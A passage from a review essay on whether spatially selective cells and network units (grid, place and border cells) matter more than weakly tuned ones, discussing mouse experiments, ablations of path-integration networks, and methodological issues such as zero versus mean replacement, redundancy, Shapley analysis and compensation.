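Grid cells kept their lattice when the box changed shape or colour, though their firing rates at individual spots changed. The maps of non-grid cells rearranged, shifting about half as far as they did in another room. Non-grid cells could therefore provide the rest of the brain with information about both which box the rat is in and where it is in that box. Grid cells are better suited to measuring movement in the same way everywhere. This study altered the surroundings, not the cells, so it is evidence about what the cells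 respond to but leaves open what the rat uses them for. It does weaken the case for treating cells with low grid scores as poorly tuned, which was also a problem with the heterogeneous control groups in the virtual knockouts by Nayebi and colleagues.

Stefanini, Kushnir and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Neural Code in the Dentate Gyrus and in CA1*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal cells in freely moving mice and trained decoders to read out position, direction of motion and speed. They ranked the cells by how much each contributed to decoding position. A cell's own tuning predicted its rank only weakly, and cells that didn't qualify as place cells still improved the estimate. Disrupting the correlations between cells made decoding worse, mostly in CA1. One would expect this if some cells are useful mainly in combination.

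The cells that Robinson and colleagues activated were also in CA1, and the two results can both be right. A decoder can extract information about position from cells without place fields, even if activating an arbitrary handful of them gives the mouse no information about where it is. The brain areas that receive signals from CA1 may also weight its cells quite differently from the researchers' decoder.

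Lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex are crude interventions. Clark and Nolan summarise a series of them, including one that Hales and colleagues reported in 2014. They make hippocampal place cells less stable and impair spatial memory, but the effects are often partial. Place cells survive, and the animals can still solve spatial tasks. Performance seems to decline most on tasks that need path integration.

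The surviving abilities count against the view that all navigation depends on grid cells, but they are consistent with the narrower view that grid cells serve path integration. The lesions cannot confirm that narrower view, because they destroy grid cells along with everything around them. Given the proportions that Diehl and colleagues found, removing the whole region would destroy between four and five other cells for every grid cell.

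### Grid cells without a grid pattern

All these comparisons assume that a grid cell can be recognised by its grid-like firing pattern. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, found that this assumption can fail during path integration, the task that grid cells are thought to support. They recorded 5,746 cells in 17 mice and identified 931 of them as grid cells from their activity while the mice foraged in a round arena 80 centimetres across.

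The same mice then did a homing task in which they left their home box, searched the arena for a lever, pressed it, and returned to the box for food. The researchers moved the lever every few trials and turned the arena between trials, and about half of the trials were in darkness. In the dark, the mice made larger errors but still headed mostly for home. These errors grew with the length of the search, as expected if the mice were adding up their own movements.

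During this task, the hexagonal patterns disappeared from the ordinary rate maps. Maps of the same cell typically had a correlation of 0.81 between separate foraging sessions, but only 0.01 between foraging and homing in the dark. The patterns survived when mice foraged with the lever in the arena, so the lever itself wasn't responsible. Uneven coverage of the floor didn't explain the loss either.

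Yet pairs of cells that tended to fire at the same time during foraging also did so in the dark homing trials, and pairs that tended to fire at different times still did (the correlation across 1,863 pairs was 0.89). Peng and colleagues trained a recurrent network on foraging data to decode the mouse's position on the torus from several grid cells at once. They then applied it to the homing task and added up the moment-to-moment changes in decoded position. The decoded direction of movement was better than chance in the dark in all 24 sessions they analysed. Half of those sessions came from a single mouse, but the main conclusions held without it.

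The grid pattern's reference frame had changed. At the start of a search, the pattern kept a fixed position relative to the room. Once the mouse reached the lever in the dark, the pattern shifted, without rotating, to a fixed position relative to the lever. This happened in 23 of the 24 sessions. Because the lever's position varied between trials, the pattern's position in the room then varied too.

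A corridor shows why this ruins the rate map. Suppose a grid cell has a spacing $\lambda$ of 60 centimetres and its activity at position $x$ is

$$a(x) = 1 + \cos\!\left[\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x-s)\right],$$

where $s$ is the position of the lever. With the lever at 0, the cell is most active at 0, 60 and 120 centimetres. With the lever at 30, it is most active at 30, 90 and 150, exactly where it was silent before. Average the two trials and the activity is 1 everywhere. The map is flat, and both the grid score and the spatial information collapse, although the cell was sharply tuned on each trial. But while the lever stays put, a given step changes the phase of the pattern (how far the mouse has got from one peak to the next) by the same amount wherever the lever is, just as a step turns the rings of band units in a path integrator. Anyone who follows the phase through the activity of several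 cells can tell how far the mouse has moved, whichever way the pattern happens to be anchored.

The orientation of the pattern also drifted in darkness, which added to the blur. The drift was greater after long searches, and on a given trial it predicted the direction in which the mouse then set off for home. This ties the grid cells to the animal's behaviour more closely than a rate map could, but it is still a correlation. Errors in cells elsewhere that track heading could have caused both the drift and the mouse's choice of direction. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the grid cells do the path integration or receive its result.

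Researchers who ranked cells by their scores from the homing task would have dismissed hundreds of working grid cells. But those cells had scored high during foraging, so the study gives no reason to think that cells with low scores in every setting serve the same function. Similarly, in the two-agent networks, units that looked poorly tuned in room coordinates responded clearly to the agents' relative position.

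The genetic experiments are also hard to interpret, because a weaker hexagonal pattern might mean that the grid cells have stopped working together or only that the pattern drifts. In the mice that Allen and colleagues studied, pairs of grid cells kept a stable relationship even though their maps were irregular. Poor signals about the mice's own movement could have made the pattern drift and impaired their homing while the grid cells themselves remained intact.

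Clark and Nolan used a natural version of this slippage to ask whether grid cells matter for behaviour. Nine mice ran along a two-metre virtual track to a reward zone, which was marked by a visible cue on some trials. Of 103 grid cells, 68 fired at fixed positions on the track over the session as a whole, and 32 fired at regular distances regardless of where the track began. Most cells switched between the two modes during a session, and grid cells recorded together usually switched together. Mice found the reward equally well in either mode when the cue was visible, but without the cue they did much better while their grid cells fired at fixed positions.

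The published version, *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour* (2024), also reports that some non-grid cells stayed anchored to the track when the grid cells did not. Some information about position must therefore have remained in this part of the cortex on the trials where the mice did worse. This suggests that a mouse without a cue relies on its grid cells in particular. But nobody controlled when the grid cells switched between anchored and unanchored firing, so the experiment can't rule out that a lapse of attention both unanchored them and made the mice worse at stopping in the right place.

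### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments silenced equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring cells in one region and compared how well the animals navigated. This is difficult because the usual genetic methods select cells by their chemistry or shape, neither of which corresponds closely to a cell's rate map. Inactivating stellate cells, a star-shaped type in the entorhinal cortex, impairs the learning of path-integration tasks, as Clark and Nolan note, but only about one in four stellate cells is a grid cell. *Parvalbumin and Somatostatin Interneurons Control Different Space-Coding Networks in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* (2017) reports that silencing one type of inhibitory cell weakened the hexagonal patterns. This changed how the surrounding circuit behaved without removing the grid cells.

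The laser method that Robinson and colleagues used selects cells by their maps. With a protein that silences cells instead of exciting them, it could in principle supply the missing test. The two groups of cells would need to be similarly active. They would also need to be large, because silencing 15 cells among many thousands may have little effect, even though activating 15 can send a misleading signal. The researchers would have to choose the cells using recordings from a foraging session, since in a homing task like that of Peng and colleagues the low-scoring group would include many grid cells.

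## Why the experiments disagree: what a score leaves out and what an ablation leaves out

The experiments on networks selected units in different ways, altered them in different ways and used different controls.

| Network | Task | Basis for choosing units | Intervention | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's agent, 2018 | Return to a hidden goal | Grid score | A quarter of the stored goal code set to zero | Random units; patchy non-grid units | Score of 126, against about 152 for each control |
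| Nayebi and colleagues, 2021 | Path integration | Grid or border score above a threshold | Activity set to zero in a layer after the recurrent one | Equal number of heterogeneous units | Error up by at most 1–4% in both groups |
| Schøyen and colleagues, 2023 | Path integration in three rooms | Symmetry of the rate map; grid score | Incoming weights set to zero | Random units | Toroidal units far more damaging than random ones, high grid scores about the same |
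| Redman and colleagues, 2024, one agent | Path integration | Grid, border or band score | Recurrent weights set to zero | Random units | Significantly more damage than random in 14 of 15 comparisons |
| Redman and colleagues, 2024, two agents | Path integration for both | The same scores; information about relative position | The same | Random units | More damage in 3 of 15 comparisons for the usual scores, 5 of 5 for relative position |
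| Image-recognition networks, 2024 | Object recognition, or none | Place, heading and border measures | Units left out of a new decoder's data | Random units | Little extra error in either group |
| Maze agent, 2023 | Reach the cheese | Inspection by eye | One value raised | No untuned channel tested | Agent often heads for the marked spot |
| Sokoban agent, 2025 | Push boxes onto targets | Inspection by eye | Stored activity erased at each step | Equal number of other channels | Levels solved down by 41%, against 10% |

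The two sets of networks that Redman and colleagues trained differ almost only in their task. Any other two networks in the table differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show what caused the disagreement. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because leaving units out of a new decoder's data tests something different from pruning them.

### What a selectivity score leaves out

A selectivity score describes how a unit's activity varies, but not what the rest of the network does with that activity. Units A and B from the earlier spatial information examples show how much this can matter. An agent visits four places equally often. A's activity in them is 4, 0, 0, 0, which scores 2 bits, and B's is 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, which scores about 0.09 bits. Suppose both units feed an output that sums its inputs, with a weight of 0.1 on A and 2 on B.

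| Ablation | Shift in the output at the four places | Root-mean-square shift |
|---|---|---|
| A set to zero | −0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| A set to its average | −0.3, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.17 |
| B set to zero | −3, −2, −2, −1 | 2.12 |
| B set to its average | −1, 0, 0, +1 | 0.71 |

The weakly tuned unit matters more by either method, but the gap is about elevenfold with zeros and only fourfold with averages. If $w$ is a unit's weight, $\bar a$ its average activity and $c$ the constant that replaces its activity, then

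$$\text{mean squared shift} = w^2\left[\operatorname{Var}(a) + (\bar a - c)^2\right].$$

The variance of the activity is 3 for A and 0.125 for B. Replacing the activity with its average removes the last term and leaves only the effect of the unit's variation with position. Replacing it with zero adds the effect of losing the unit's average level, which accounts for a quarter of the mean squared shift for A and eight ninths for B. With zero replacement, a unit can therefore look important because of its average activity even if its tuning contributes almost nothing.

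If the weights were equal, A would matter more than B by either method. So how much selective units matter in a real network depends partly on the weights that training gives them. None of the ablations in the table appears to have matched its groups for outgoing weight.

Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, compared units' spatial selectivity with the strength of their outgoing connections. They trained a network of 256 recurrent units to identify which of 100 irregular rooms a simulated rat was in and where it was in that room. The network received only noisy signals about the rat's movement and its occasional contacts with a wall. A few units were highly selective for position, and many were only weakly selective. The less selective units tended to have stronger connections to the outputs that identified the room.

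This is plausible because a unit that is equally active throughout one room and silent in the other 99 has a flat rate map in its own room, so it scores 0 bits there even though its activity identifies the room perfectly. However, the finding concerns the outputs that identify the room, not the two that give the rat's coordinates, and Kanitscheider and Fiete ablated no units. Removing the units that identify the room might still have harmed the position estimate, since the network's position error fell once it had identified the room.

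A faint signal can have a strong effect even without a large weight. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, 2024) trained a small recurrent network to continue a chaotic time series and measured each unit's contribution by removing units in many combinations. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, but its contribution to the output was large. They attribute such mismatches to how other units and the output layer transform a unit's signal.

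The same problem arises with patterns of activity across many units. In the navigation networks of *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, the sixth-largest pattern accounted for only 4.1 per cent of the variation in activity, but holding it fixed reduced performance by 93 per cent on trials with no cue marking the reward zone. The activity stayed within its normal range, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could also shift the agent's stopping place by altering fewer than 2 per cent of the units if they chose them by their measured effect on behaviour. They needed larger groups when they chose units by how strongly those units took part in the main patterns.

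Outgoing weight doesn't reliably predict importance either. *Shannon observables* (2025) removed single units from networks that recognise handwritten digits. It compared the loss of accuracy with the size of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights and with the size and variability of its activity. None of these measures predicted the damage consistently from layer to layer. A measure from information theory did better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 overall, but the layers had only five units each. Matching groups of units for weight and activity therefore removes two known confounds, but the groups may still differ in other ways that matter.

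### Redundancy and the readout

Suppose the network also has an exact copy of A, again with a weight of 0.1. At the first location, the two units together add 0.8 to the output. If a researcher silences one of them and leaves the output's weights fixed, the contribution falls to 0.4. If the researcher instead trains a new readout without that unit, the readout can give the remaining unit a weight of 0.2 and recover the full 0.8. The silenced unit therefore appears to matter only when the readout is fixed.

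Redundancy can hide a unit's importance even with a fixed readout. Suppose the agent has two copies of a unit and turns left whenever their combined contribution exceeds 0.3. If either copy is enough on its own, silencing one never changes the agent's behaviour, but silencing both stops it from turning left. Leavitt and Morcos raised this problem with removing one unit at a time.

Shapley-value analysis, a method from game theory, avoids the problem by removing units in many combinations. In principle, the researcher adds the units to the network in every possible order, records how much performance changes when a given unit joins, and averages the changes. Whichever copy of A joins first makes the turn possible, and the other adds nothing. Each copy joins first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the credit.

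Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied the method to a small network that plays Space Invaders. Silencing one unit alone hardly affected the score, yet that unit ranked first when they considered combined removals. They also found a few pairs of units in which removing the second repaired the damage from removing the first. Neuroscientists have seen similar recoveries after second lesions in brains.

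In this experiment, cutting the top-ranked unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, although removing the whole unit did almost none. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the most critical contributions to connections through which two units inhibit themselves and each other. The self-connection probably restrains the unit, so that without it the unit sends a harmful signal to the rest of the network. A partly disconnected unit can therefore do more harm than a missing one. Redman and colleagues only partly disconnected the units they ablated in the path integrators, so some of the damage could have arisen in this way.

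A full Shapley analysis of 4,096 units is infeasible, but researchers could analyse groups of units instead. The 18 clusters that Schøyen and colleagues found have 262,144 possible combinations. Sampling 1,000 random orders, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, would require only about 18,000 tests. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method from a single performance score to outputs with many values, so researchers could also use it to find which of a path integrator's place-cell outputs each cluster supports. One drawback is that Shapley values are averaged partly over networks with most of their units missing, which may work quite differently from the intact network.

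### The choice of replacement value

Two laboratories could study the same units in the same network and reach opposite conclusions about which matters more, if one sets each unit to zero and the other sets it to its average. Suppose A has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of 3. Setting each unit to zero shifts the output by 2.0 for A and 3.2 for B, so B looks more important. Setting each to its average shifts the output by 1.7 for A and 1.1 for B, so A looks more important.

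Holding a unit at its average can do more damage than setting it to zero. Suppose a later unit switches on whenever A's activity exceeds 0.5, which normally happens only in the first place. Setting A to zero makes the later unit wrong only in that place. Holding A at its average of 1 keeps the later unit on everywhere, so it is wrong in the other three places. An effect like this may explain why Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average did more damage in image classifiers. Zeroing tends to make units with high, steady activity look more important than they are, and holding units at their average can do the same for those that are usually silent.

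Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is the harm done when the replacement value gives the rest of the network false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using sentences it had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, this constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as setting the component to zero and 33.0 per cent as much as setting it to its average.

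By this reasoning, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from zero being an unsuitable value, not from the missing information. These components were attention heads and whole blocks of units, so the proportion may not apply to single spatial units. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that reducing a language model to the parts needed for one task meant keeping more parts when the rest were set to zero than when they were replaced with averages. A part can therefore seem necessary only because of how it was removed.

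This problem probably affected the spatial experiments to different degrees. The units that DeepMind silenced could have negative activity, so zero may lie in the middle of a unit's normal range. In the path integrators of Nayebi, Schøyen and their colleagues, activity can't fall below zero. A border unit in these networks is normally at zero when the agent is in the middle of the room, but a unit that is always active never is. If the control units had steadier activity than the selective ones, setting them to zero would have done more damage and hidden some of the selective units' importance. Silent units in a control group have the opposite effect, because setting them to zero changes nothing.

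### Compensation by other units

Other units can also offset the loss of an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated an attention layer in a language model, and a later layer seemed to take over its function. As a result, the damage from ablating a layer corresponded poorly to the layer's direct effect on the output. The weights stayed fixed, so the compensation did not come from further training.

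*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components were already counteracting the ablated one before its removal. Suppose one unit adds 10 to an output and a later unit responds by subtracting 3, for a total of 7. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction it caused, so the output falls by 7 instead of 10, as if the later unit had compensated for the loss.

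To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two units that carried more than half of the effect, then weakened or reversed the signal from those units in steps. If a backup switches on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly linearly with the signal, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. The researchers did not choose the 81 components at random.

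In the numerical example, 7 correctly measures how much the output depends on the first unit, but it is misleading as a measure of that unit's direct contribution. Opposing units would matter to the dispute over selectivity if they acted on selective units more than on others, but nobody appears to have looked for opposing units in a path integrator.

The navigation networks in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds* correct some of their own errors. After a sudden change of speed, the network's location signal was wrong for one step and correct again on the next. This correction depended on many weak patterns of connections and largely failed when the researchers kept only the two strongest patterns. A network like this might also correct small errors that an ablation introduces, which would make the ablated units look unimportant.

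An animal's brain can also compensate by changing after it loses cells. Schøyen and colleagues suggest measuring path integration repeatedly after such a loss. If the brain adapts slowly enough, the animal's errors should rise sharply and then decline.

### Tests that are too short or too easy

A short test can miss serious damage to the mechanism that updates position, and the path integrators in the table all followed paths of only 20 steps. Suppose an ablation adds an error of 1 millimetre at each step, always in the same direction. The total error reaches 1 metre after 1,000 steps, but after 20 steps it is only 2 centimetres, which is easy to miss if the intact network is already off by 10 centimetres. If the direction is random at each step, the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 4 millimetres after 20 steps and 3 centimetres after 1,000.

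Tests under familiar conditions can also miss damage. In the *High-rank connectivity scaffolds* networks, holding the third-largest activity pattern fixed seemed to matter only when the agent moved at speeds unlike those in training. The paper also tested networks whose recurrent connections were rebuilt from only their strongest patterns. With five patterns, the agent earned more than 75 per cent of the rewards at familiar speeds. At one unfamiliar range of speeds, it earned no rewards on trials without a cue, even with 128 patterns.

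Extra information can also compensate for damage to a network. The network that Kanitscheider and Fiete trained used contacts with walls to correct the drift in its position estimate. If a researcher ablated the units that track movement, the error might grow only between contacts and shrink again at the next wall. Averaging the error over the whole path would hide much of this growth.

### A fairer comparison

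A better experiment would use several independently trained networks and score their units in the reference frame of the task. For two agents, the score could use their position relative to each other. For the mice that Peng and colleagues studied, it could use position relative to the lever. Researchers should choose the frame before ablating any units. If they try many frames and keep the one that best predicts damage, its success may be due to chance.

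Each strongly selective unit then needs a weakly selective partner with similar average activity and outgoing weight. The partner's activity should also vary about as much overall, but with speed or heading instead of position. A and B would be a poor match because, although their average activity is the same, A's variance is 24 times B's, and in the first example B's weight is 20 times A's.

Selective units might matter because training gives them larger weights, so matching them with other units on activity and weights could hide a real effect. Researchers should therefore also compare unmatched groups to see whether the network relies more on its selective units. The matched comparison then shows whether it would still do so if the units' activity and weights were alike.

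Both comparisons should keep the network's own readout fixed and remove larger and larger groups until the network fails. They should repeat each ablation, replacing the units' values with zeros, averages and values the units had at other moments. If each unit's replacement value comes from a different moment, the group no longer represents any one position, and the damage shows how much the network depended on the group's information. If all the values come from the same moment, the group represents a consistent but false position, and a network that uses the group should place the agent nearer to that position.

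The outcome measured should be behaviour, such as how often an agent reaches its goal. For a network that only outputs its position, it should be the position error on long paths and at unfamiliar speeds. Researchers could start from the public code that Schøyen and colleagues used.
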